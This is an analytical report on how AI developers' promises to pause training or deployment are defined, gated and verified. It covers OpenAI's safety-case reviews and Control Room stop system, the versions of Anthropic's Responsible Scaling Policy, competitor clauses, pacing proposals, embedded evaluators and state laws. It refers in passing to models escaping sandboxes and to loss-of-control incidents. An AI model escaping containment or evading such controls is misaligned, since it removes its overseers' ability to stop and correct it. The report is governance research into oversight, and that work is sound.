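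All the reviewers work for the company, and some lead the research that a veto would delay. But any one of them can veto, so a head of safety with doubts doesn't need to persuade the others. OpenAI also wants performance reviews to hold the senior people in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and any incidents. This gives them a reason to be careful before the run starts. It could also tempt them to play down incidents afterwards, which is one reason to have auditors with access to the records.

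The proposal would also change how a pause ends. In September, OpenAI told the press only that it would resume training once it was confident in its safeguards. Under the guidelines, a new problem that undermines a safety case, such as a flaw in the sandbox, should trigger a prepared plan to pause every affected run. Since continuing a run requires an approved safety case, the team would have to repair the case and get the reviewers' approval again. The pause would still have no fixed length, but it would have an exit condition, and a named group would decide whether the team had met it.

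| | Astra's passage | A frontier RL run under the September proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Which activity? | The release, and research that fell short of the new controls | Starting or continuing the run |
| For whom? | Customers, and researchers working with Astra | The team training the model |
| How long? | 27 days from the first warning to the rollout; longer for the strongest cyber functions | Until the reviewers approve the case |
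| Who decides? | OpenAI, which named no person or body in its announcements | Senior leaders, each with a veto |
| What ends it? | OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient | An approved safety case, with no published pass mark |
| Who can check? | Anyone could see the launch and read OpenAI's account of its tests | Internal oversight bodies, and auditors if OpenAI gives them enough access |

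The published guidelines set no pass mark, a weakness they share with the Preparedness Framework. Two reviewers could read the same safety case and disagree about whether a small chance of an escape was acceptable, with no figure to settle it. OpenAI was already putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, but it restarted training three days later, and it is unclear how many of those runs had a complete safety case by then.

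By November, OpenAI had built part of the gate into its computers. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a system called Control Room, which gives every research task an identifier. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, which denies the request if someone has stopped the task. A stop takes effect within 35 seconds rather than immediately, because the software stores each permission for a short time. Any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification.

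Control Room also addresses the failure of an automatic stop on 20 September. If the system breaks down or someone attacks it, it blocks all requests from frontier research until it is working again. OpenAI was about to extend this to its other research, and OpenAI also searches for models running outside the system. These measures would make it much harder for a research team to skip approval, whether by accident or on purpose. But the software checks only whether a justification has been approved, so a poor argument that satisfied the reviewers would still open the gate.

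## When a promise to pause binds

OpenAI's Control Room can stop a model within 35 seconds, but someone still has to decide to stop it. Whether the company must do so depends on what it has promised, and sometimes on a single word of the promise.

METR separates commitments to halt deployment from commitments to halt development. A company that has promised only to halt deployment can keep training a model it considers too dangerous to release, and may make it more dangerous by doing so. If it has promised only to halt development, it has to stop training at some point but has made no promise about the models it already sells.

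At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, to "not develop or deploy" a model if it could not keep the risks below them. In ordinary English, that rules out both development and deployment. Yet METR found that the policies of three companies, Amazon, Naver and xAI, cover only deployment, though all three were among the first signatories.

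The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and a company that sets its thresholds high enough may never reach them. The phrase "could not" is also somewhat open to argument, because a company with unfinished safeguards might say that it can reduce the risk, just not yet. Another part of the commitments mostly resolves this by calling for companies to continue only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, though each company makes that assessment itself.

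### "Pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment"

Anthropic had made a similar promise eight months before Seoul. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind its ability to build stronger models. It organised the procedures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

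Readers have disputed what "and/or" requires. On a loose reading, Anthropic could choose which activity to stop. On a strict reading, the missing safeguard determines the choice. The policy separated *containment measures*, which Anthropic needed before it trained or stored a dangerous model, from *deployment measures*, which it needed before customers or staff used one. Suppose a test during training showed that a model was close to the next level:

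| What is missing | What the loose reading would allow | What the strict reading requires |
|---|---|---|
| Containment measures | Delaying the launch while training continues | Pausing training |
| Deployment measures | Pausing training but launching the model anyway | Delaying the launch; training may continue |
| Both | Stopping only one of the two activities | Stopping both |

The rest of the policy supports the strict reading. If a test gave a warning and the containment measures weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training and analyse the risk. If the test turned out to be too cautious, it could write new tests, update the policy and continue. If the model really was close to the next level, Anthropic could not resume training until it had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic had to lock down the weights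 immediately and consider deleting them.

Two summaries of the policy also avoid the loose reading. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training if safety procedures fall behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a commitment to pause "the development and deployment process". Anthropic therefore almost certainly meant the strict reading, but a reader could not tell this from only the sentence people quote.

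"Scaling" was ambiguous too. Anthropic defined it as making AI systems more capable, through either more computing power or better algorithms. By that definition, a pause in scaling would also stop research into better algorithms, much of which needs no large training run. But the procedure for responding to a warning mentioned only training, so Anthropic could probably have continued this research throughout a pause.

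Version 1.0 did make the promise to pause more believable by committing Anthropic to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. Its partners would keep the models they already had, which would also bring in some revenue.

### From version 2 to version 3.4

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but loosened the rules on testing. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months, as well as after each large increase in capability, and the new version extended the three-month interval to six months.

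In its list of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits to lapses under the old rules. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible. They also show an advantage of precise promises, which make it easier to tell when a company has broken them.

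Version 2.2, of May 2025, settled the old dispute in a footnote. Anthropic could continue training once it met the required security standard, even if it had not met the deployment standard. If it had not met the security standard, it would pause training of any model at least as capable as the one that required that standard. Under another footnote, Anthropic would resolve unintentional ambiguities in the policy by following the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

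A company can also keep its promise to pause but change the requirements it must meet to avoid pausing. In version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the systems that handle the weights. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying the ASL-3 standards to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat depended on large numbers of users, so the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected it. That may well be right, but if Anthropic did not yet meet the older standard, the change allowed it to avoid a pause.

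In version 3.0 (February 2026), Anthropic dropped the general rule. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It moved its commitments to delay development to an appendix, where they depend on what rivals are doing. The table compares the earlier promises with the strongest one in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

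| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4, if Anthropic is in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which activity? | Training or deployment, depending on the missing measures | Training or deployment, depending on the missing standard | Development and deployment |
| For whom? | Anthropic's teams and users of the new model; partners keep older models | Anthropic's teams and users of the affected model | Anthropic's teams and users of the affected model |
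| How long? | Until the measures are in place | Until the standard, or an equally strong interim measure, is in place | As long as needed, but only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Who decides? | Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What ends it? | The required measures | The required standard or its interim equivalent | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the loss of the lead |
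| Who can check? | Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, receive the test results | The public gets summaries, and a third party reviews procedure about once a year | The public gets Risk Reports, some of which outsiders must review |

### Appendix A, scenario by scenario

The appendix covers three scenarios, two of which apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic uses this term only for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a doubling of the rate of progress and signs that it will accelerate further.

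This standard is very high. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not be "highly capable" in this sense unless it also met the research threshold. Anthropic still promises protections against such misuse, but Appendix A would not require the company to delay the model.

The **Anthropic in the lead** scenario applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic stopped work in March with a year's lead and learned in June that a rival was two months behind, it could probably restart in June, even though its model would be no safer than in March.

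This commitment is easier to leave than to enter. Anthropic needs clear evidence about other companies' private work to enter it, which it will rarely have, but can leave once it stops believing it is ahead. Alaga and Schuett recommended the opposite for coordinated pauses, with stricter tests for resuming than for stopping.

**Competitors have strong safety measures.** This commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay its own work until it can. The commitment lapses if even one of those competitors cannot make that argument.

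**General upleveling** applies when a competitor has introduced a significantly better safeguard than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it for about the same effort or less. Anthropic will then make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. Of the three scenarios, only this one can apply to ordinary frontier models.

None of these scenarios requires Anthropic to stop if it has a dangerous model and a careless rival is close behind. That situation is probably the most dangerous and may be the most likely. For cases the appendix does not cover, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. This repeats the earlier "and/or", but the wording matters less because Anthropic promises only to consider pausing.

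Version 3.0 did not include that sentence when Anthropic first issued it. The company added it in April 2026 after readers asked for clarification, and explained that it had always been free to pause whenever it saw fit. That was true, as it is of any company. A company can meet a duty to consider pausing by discussing a pause at a meeting, even if it then decides against one.

Under the policy, Anthropic may decide that AI systems like its own pose a high risk but continue partly because rivals pose the same risk anyway. It must then publish what it knows about those rivals, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. These steps make it more awkward to continue and give critics something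 to examine, but they do not stop the work.

Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so the public might not learn that a promise has been dropped until that day.

California's SB 53 gives some companies' promises legal force. A large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes under the act, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But Anthropic handles such legal requirements in separate documents, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break California law.

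### Clauses about less careful rivals

Competitor clauses are older than version 3. In version 1.0, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that an imminent global catastrophe was likely. Anthropic would have done so only in consultation with governments, and would have made its case publicly as far as possible. In a footnote on measuring risk, it refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, because that could start a "race to the bottom".

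By version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in response to an ordinary competitor. The competitor would have to have passed, or be about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

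OpenAI has a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first:

- confirm rigorously that this has happened;
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
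- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The clause lowers the standard a model has to meet, so it can end a delay even if the model has not improved. The public acknowledgement is the most useful of the four conditions for outsiders, because OpenAI would violate its own policy if it relaxed its rules without saying so publicly.

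If a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove many of its own and still meet the requirement to be more protective than the rival. Other companies with similar clauses could then cite OpenAI to justify reducing theirs. Even if each stayed slightly more protective than the one before it, all of them could end up close to the least careful developer. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but it depends on OpenAI's own estimate of how much harm the rival's system has already made possible.

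### The argument against pausing alone

These clauses rest on an argument that Anthropic makes most fully in the introduction to version 3.4. It has four steps:

1. The danger to society depends on what all AI developers do, not on one company.
2. If a careful developer pauses, less careful ones will continue.
3. The developers with the weakest protections will then set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
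4. The world could therefore be less safe than if the careful developer had continued.

Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

The first step is hard to dispute, but the second is a prediction, and the evidence for it is mixed. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Chinese leader Xi Jinping dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Neither government seemed likely to make its companies wait. But Alberto also argues that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that China is far behind. If so, a pause would need the agreement of far fewer rivals than the argument implies.

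The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's own race towards more powerful AI induces others to race. If that is true, Anthropic causes part of the competition it gives as a reason not to stop, and stopping might ease that competition. Anthropic could reply that a rival would be more likely to use the time to catch up. The pauses of summer 2026 don't settle the question, because they lasted only weeks and covered only part of each company's work.

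The third step depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that is twelve months ahead and pauses for three is still ahead when it resumes. Meanwhile, it can keep selling its existing models and do safety research on them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. A long pause would do the company more harm, because customers and researchers might leave, and research on today's models might not apply to a rival's stronger ones.

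Anthropic's influence on other companies may also survive some loss of position. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which one company's good practices spread to others. For example, when a safety practice attracts someone to Anthropic, he asks the new employee to tell the companies they turned down about it. He says this strategy works best for the leading company but still works somewhat for one that is behind. thezvi takes this as a reason not to race for the lead, especially because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

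The fourth step requires comparing the risk that a pause removes from the careful company's own work with the risk added by its lost influence. Total risk rises only if the added risk is greater. Suppose a company's next model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing alone would make the world less safe only if it raised the chance of a catastrophe from everyone else's models by more than 2 percentage points. Anthropic gives no figures for either risk, and nobody could estimate them with much confidence.

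The comparison also depends on the danger. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's model, withholding one more model achieves little. But a model that might escape its developer's control adds its own chance of disaster, whatever rivals have built. The argument is therefore weaker for loss of control than for misuse, and most of the incidents that led to the pauses of 2026 concerned loss of control.

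Any developer can also make this argument. Each can regard itself as careful and its rivals as reckless, and if all of them do, nobody stops. Anthropic accepts that this is a collective action problem, and thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. Until that happens, Anthropic judges its own. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic's argument could be correct even if the company profits from it, but outsiders have good reason to want someone else to check its premises.

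The argument is strongest against an unconditional promise to stop for as long as safety requires, roughly what version 1.0 contained. It is much weaker against a short pause, a pause by a company that is well ahead, or a pause to fix a model that its developer can't control. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to delay in only some of these cases.

### Proposals to slow down together

If the problem with pausing alone is that rivals continue, the obvious answer is for companies to slow down together. Employees of AI companies called for joint pacing in a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, an industry leader used their phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

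Amodei wants to slow progress in capabilities, not a particular activity such as training. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was increasingly helping build its successors. And after the attack on Hugging Face, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

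Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argued, even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says he wanted companies to use the time to improve their operations, work on alignment, study what happens inside models, and test them for longer.

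His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

| Step | What it involves | What it would slow |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get access like that of employees and check whether a company follows its stated practices | Nothing directly |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress" | Progress in capabilities, once someone sets a limit |
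| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance | Whatever the governments agree to slow |

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which makes promises easier to verify but does not slow development. The limit on speed is in the second step, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. His summary of the plan gives no rate for that limit. "Unchecked" also needs a definition. If it means progress that evaluators have not reviewed, a company could advance as fast as it liked as long as the evaluators kept up. If it means progress that is out of control, the limit might apply only in an emergency.

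Leaders of rival companies quickly endorsed the essay, but they didn't all want to slow the same thing. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call too, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from public release. That would delay deployment, but internal models could keep improving at full speed, so it would do little about Amodei's first worry, that AI is speeding up its own development inside the companies.

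In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into a five-part outline for legislation. Three parts cover risk assessments, tests and audits, and embedded evaluators. The other two concern speed. One sets limits meant to stop full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds the next generation of AI, and the other is a rule on pacing. Listing them separately suggests that the limits would restrict only that route to progress, while pacing would apply to the whole frontier. Amodei described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily as "first steps" that it hoped to formalise over time, so they were not yet firm commitments.

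In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". That seems to conflict with the policy under which Anthropic would strongly consider a pause, and with the pauses it had carried out that summer, unless he meant AI development in general and the policy refers to particular models at one company. He also wrote that if Anthropic came to believe it was impossible to build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise is broader than anything in Appendix A, since it mentions neither a lead nor rivals. But it appears in an essay, not in the policy, and only Anthropic can say whether it has come to believe this.

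## How outsiders can check a pause, a stage or a gate

OpenAI restarted its frontier training on 1 October 2026 but did not disclose this until 23 October, as The Straits Times reported. For those 22 days, people outside the company had no way of knowing that the September pause had ended. OpenAI hadn't broken a promise, because it had said it would resume once it was confident in its safeguards but had not said it would announce the restart.

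A broken promise would have been just as hard to detect. If OpenAI had resumed training in September while claiming to be paused, customers would not have noticed, because they would still have had the same models.

### What each restriction leaves visible

| Restriction | What anyone can see | What only insiders and admitted reviewers can see |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training | The announcement | Which training jobs ran, and when |
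| Pause in internal use | The announcement | Who used the model, for what and with which permissions |
| Delayed or shelved release | That the launch has not happened | The test results, and whether anyone still plans a launch |
| Staged release | Which customers and features the latest stage covers | Why the company opened that stage |
| Gated access | The criteria, if the company publishes them, and the result of one's own application | The full list of users and what they do with the model |
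| Deployment gate | The launch, and whatever the company publishes about its tests | The full evidence, any dissent and who decided |
| Suspension | That requests to the model fail | Whether staff still use it |

Customers can check a staged release because it restricts them, but a training pause restricts the company's own staff, so only they notice it directly.

Outsiders can learn a little from a distance. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, argues that a one-gigawatt computing cluster makes economic sense only for frontier training, and that satellite data can often reveal how a data centre gets its power. But satellite data can't show which model the chips are training. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, its other models used most of the freed computing power, so total use hardly changed.

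Belfield suggests that companies disclose more before a large training run, including its expected start and end dates, its computing power and the location of the cluster. They could give the most sensitive details only to their home governments. An announced end date would also help outsiders check a pause. If a company paused a run for three weeks, the run should finish about three weeks late unless the company cut it short. If the company finished the full run on time, a regulator would have reason to ask how.

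### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic already publishes some information about models it has not released. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses an unreleased model it calls Model 2 and has a section on the review that models go through before internal deployment. When GovAI analysed the policy behind these reports in March, no other frontier company was explaining its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

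Anthropic's Risk Reports could reveal a broken pause. If Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must keep to that description or disclose any noteworthy departure, generally in the next report. So if it had listed a pause as a safeguard and ended it early, it would have to say so. But the disclosure could come months later, and outsiders would be relying on Anthropic to report on itself, which GovAI calls "grading its own homework".

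Anthropic's employees are a further check, since some of them would probably know about a broken pause long before the public did. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and to update its board on such reports every quarter.

The policy also provides for external review. An outside organisation receives the report with only the redactions Anthropic needs for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks it to publish comments within 30 days. The reviewers assess the report's reasoning and say whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Neither they nor their managers may have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

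Anthropic has to arrange a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is too heavily redacted for readers to meaningfully judge its conclusions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not asked for a review of the August report. METR reviewed parts of it anyway, with Anthropic's cooperation.

METR's reviews have found problems that ordinary readers would have struggled to see. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that its models posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research, but only because of evidence that appeared later; it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that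 the risk had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

These reviews come too late to check a short pause while it is under way. The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the automated research section on 5 November, 113 days later. Most of the pauses in 2026 were shorter than that.

External review may soon become compulsory. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which defines a "highly capable" model. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. In a document dated the day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though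 Anthropic was uncertain.

The policy applies the label to individual models, so Anthropic could argue that it has met the threshold without yet having a highly capable model. That argument will be harder to make once it builds the models it expects to build. The decision also makes Anthropic's promises to delay development more relevant, though whether it must delay still depends on its rivals.

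### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could check a pause much faster if they worked inside the company as *embedded evaluators*. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators could watch models in training, follow decisions and talk to staff. Amodei and Altman promised in September to admit them, and Anthropic chose its first within a week.

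Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, partly because some of it is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". That information would also show whether a training run had stopped, so an evaluator with access to it could check a pause that the public could not.

Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, but they shouldn't need any of these to find out whether a training run has stopped.

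What they may publish matters as much as what they can see. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| | What evaluators get | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First tier (SecureBio) | Access for narrow investigations | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second tier | More information | Their findings, without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third tier (METR) | Access like an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

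An evaluator in the first tier might learn of a broken pause but would need Anthropic's permission to tell the public. In the other two tiers, Anthropic could still ask for redactions, but evaluators could publicly challenge these without revealing the redacted material. Readers would then at least know that something was missing.

These rights were disputed. Amodei had written that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some talks. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

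The companies were worried about leaks to rivals. One measure under discussion was having employees observe the evaluators at work. That might protect trade secrets, but staff would be less likely to mention a broken pause in front of a colleague. METR had proposed letting evaluators interview staff in private.

A reviewer with deep access can find out a lot about a developer's training. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers examined internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. They learned that Anthropic had completed training runs for three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR could therefore have contradicted a claim that Anthropic had stopped all training during those months,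 but Anthropic had claimed only to have paused some of its RL.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on many points.

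Redactions should be less of an obstacle to checking a pause than they were when METR tried to explain why Anthropic's research had sped up. A full explanation of the speedup would have contained trade secrets, but to confirm a pause, an evaluator only has to publish two dates and whether any work continued between them. The dates could still be sensitive, since they might help rivals guess when a model will come out, but Anthropic did let METR publish the months in which its runs finished.

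It is also easier to verify that a company has stopped training than that a model is safe. Researchers told NPR that test results are often weak evidence of how a model will behave outside the test (NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026)). Outsiders can check whether a training job ran on a particular day by looking at the records, provided these are complete and unaltered.

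Evaluators also need to be independent enough to report bad news. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic, by contrast, pays Accenture for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against significant commercial ties of this kind. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but it would still lose business.

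OpenAI moved more slowly. In October, it was still "actively finalizing contracts" with assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had also just dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

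The following month, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The work described for Apollo and Goodfire concerns how models behave, not whether OpenAI keeps its promises to stop. Goodfire would presumably notice if a run it was analysing stopped, but it might not know about OpenAI's other runs.

### What state laws add

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about risk. Illinois also requires outside audits. None of these duties is aimed specifically at pauses, and some would not cover a developer breaking one.

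A company's duty to follow its framework covers only what the framework contains. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their 2026 pauses in blog posts and incident reports, so ending one early would not necessarily violate the company's framework. If the framework contained a rule for pausing, breaking that rule could lead to a penalty.

Incident reporting would not help much either. California normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours, but these incidents are events such as serious harm or loss of control. Restarting training early does not count, although an accident during the restarted run might.

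The ban on false statements is more useful. If a company said it had paused training to reduce a catastrophic risk but kept the run going, it would be making a false statement about how it manages that risk. But a prosecutor would first have to discover the lie, and a vague announcement, such as "we have paused our new model", would be hard to prove false. The ban also would not have required OpenAI to announce its October restart, because silence is not a false statement.

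California also receives summaries of risks from internal use, normally every quarter, but the companies write them themselves. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a developer just large enough to face it.

Auditors could catch a company breaking a pause if they can inspect its computing records and the audit covers the pause. If they only check whether the company has published the right documents, they will probably miss it.

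### The September pause as a test

Suppose OpenAI had secretly restarted training on 27 September, while the pause on its most capable models was supposed to be in force. The table shows what each method of checking could have revealed if it had been in place.

| Means of checking | Would it reveal the restart? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and the press | No, unless an employee leaked it | At any time, or never |
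| A Risk Report like Anthropic's | Only if the company admitted it | Up to about seven months later |
| External review of that report | Possibly, if the reviewers saw training records | Later still |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if they could see all training jobs | Within days, though the public might wait longer |
| Incident reports to a state | No | |
| A ban on false statements | No, but it could punish the lie once someone had proved it | After an investigation |
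| An outside audit | Yes, if it covered the pause and the computing records | At the next audit |

The seven months assume a restart just after the cutoff date for one of Anthropic's reports on its models. Anthropic may publish that report 30 days after the cutoff, and the next report, the first that could cover the restart, six months after that.

OpenAI had no embedded evaluators in place during the real pause, and it named no other outsider who could confirm that training had stopped. The pilot review by METR and Redwood Research did not confirm it either, since it had another purpose and the reviewers had not verified OpenAI's later fixes. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word for when the pause began, what it covered and when it ended. There is no particular reason to doubt the company's account, since it disclosed the incident itself and the pause was costly, but a dishonest company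 could have issued the same statements.

### Rewriting a vague promise

Consider the promise "we will pause if risks become too high". A company could keep it without ever stopping anything, because only the company decides what counts as too high. A version that outsiders could check might read:

> If a model in training gains unauthorised access to any computer outside its sandbox, we will stop all training and internal use of that model, and of every model built from the same base weights, within 24 hours. Only the team investigating the cause may run these models. The stop will last at least 14 days. It will end when our head of safety and our outside evaluator both confirm in writing that we have closed the route the model used, and that the model has failed to escape in 500 further attempts. We will announce the stop and the restart within two days of each. The evaluator will have continuous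 access to the records of every job on our research clusters, and may publish without our approval whether we have kept this promise.

| | The vague promise | The precise promise | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which activity? | Not stated | Training and internal use of the model and its close relatives | The evaluator reads the job records |
| For whom? | Not stated | Everyone except the investigators | The evaluator compares the users in the records with the list of investigators |
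| How long? | Not stated | At least 14 days | Anyone can count the days between the announcements, and the evaluator can confirm the dates |
| Who decides? | The company | An event starts the stop; the head of safety and the evaluator end it | Both sign the confirmation |
| What ends it? | Not stated | A closed route and 500 attempts without an escape | The evaluator sees the repair and the test results |
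| Who can check? | Nobody | The evaluator | Anyone can read what the evaluator publishes |

Under this promise, OpenAI would have had to announce its October restart by 3 October instead of 23 October. The restart itself would also have broken the promise, because the pause lasted at most 11 days.

That second result shows one drawback. If the company fixes the problem in three days, it still has to wait another 11. If 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each stood idle for the full 14 days, the company would lose about $67 million, though it could reduce the loss by using the chips for unrelated models. A harmless mistake, such as a wrong setting that lets a model reach an empty test server, would trigger the same stop as a serious attack.

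The precise promise also covers fewer dangers. If a model learned to design a dangerous virus without leaving its sandbox, the promise would not require the company to stop. The vague promise covers that danger, at least in principle. The company would need a separate precise clause for each danger it could foresee, and could keep the vague promise for the rest.

The details may also become outdated quickly. A test of five hundred attempts might be hard this year but easy next year. Anthropic stopped specifying lists of controls for future models because it found them "overly rigid".

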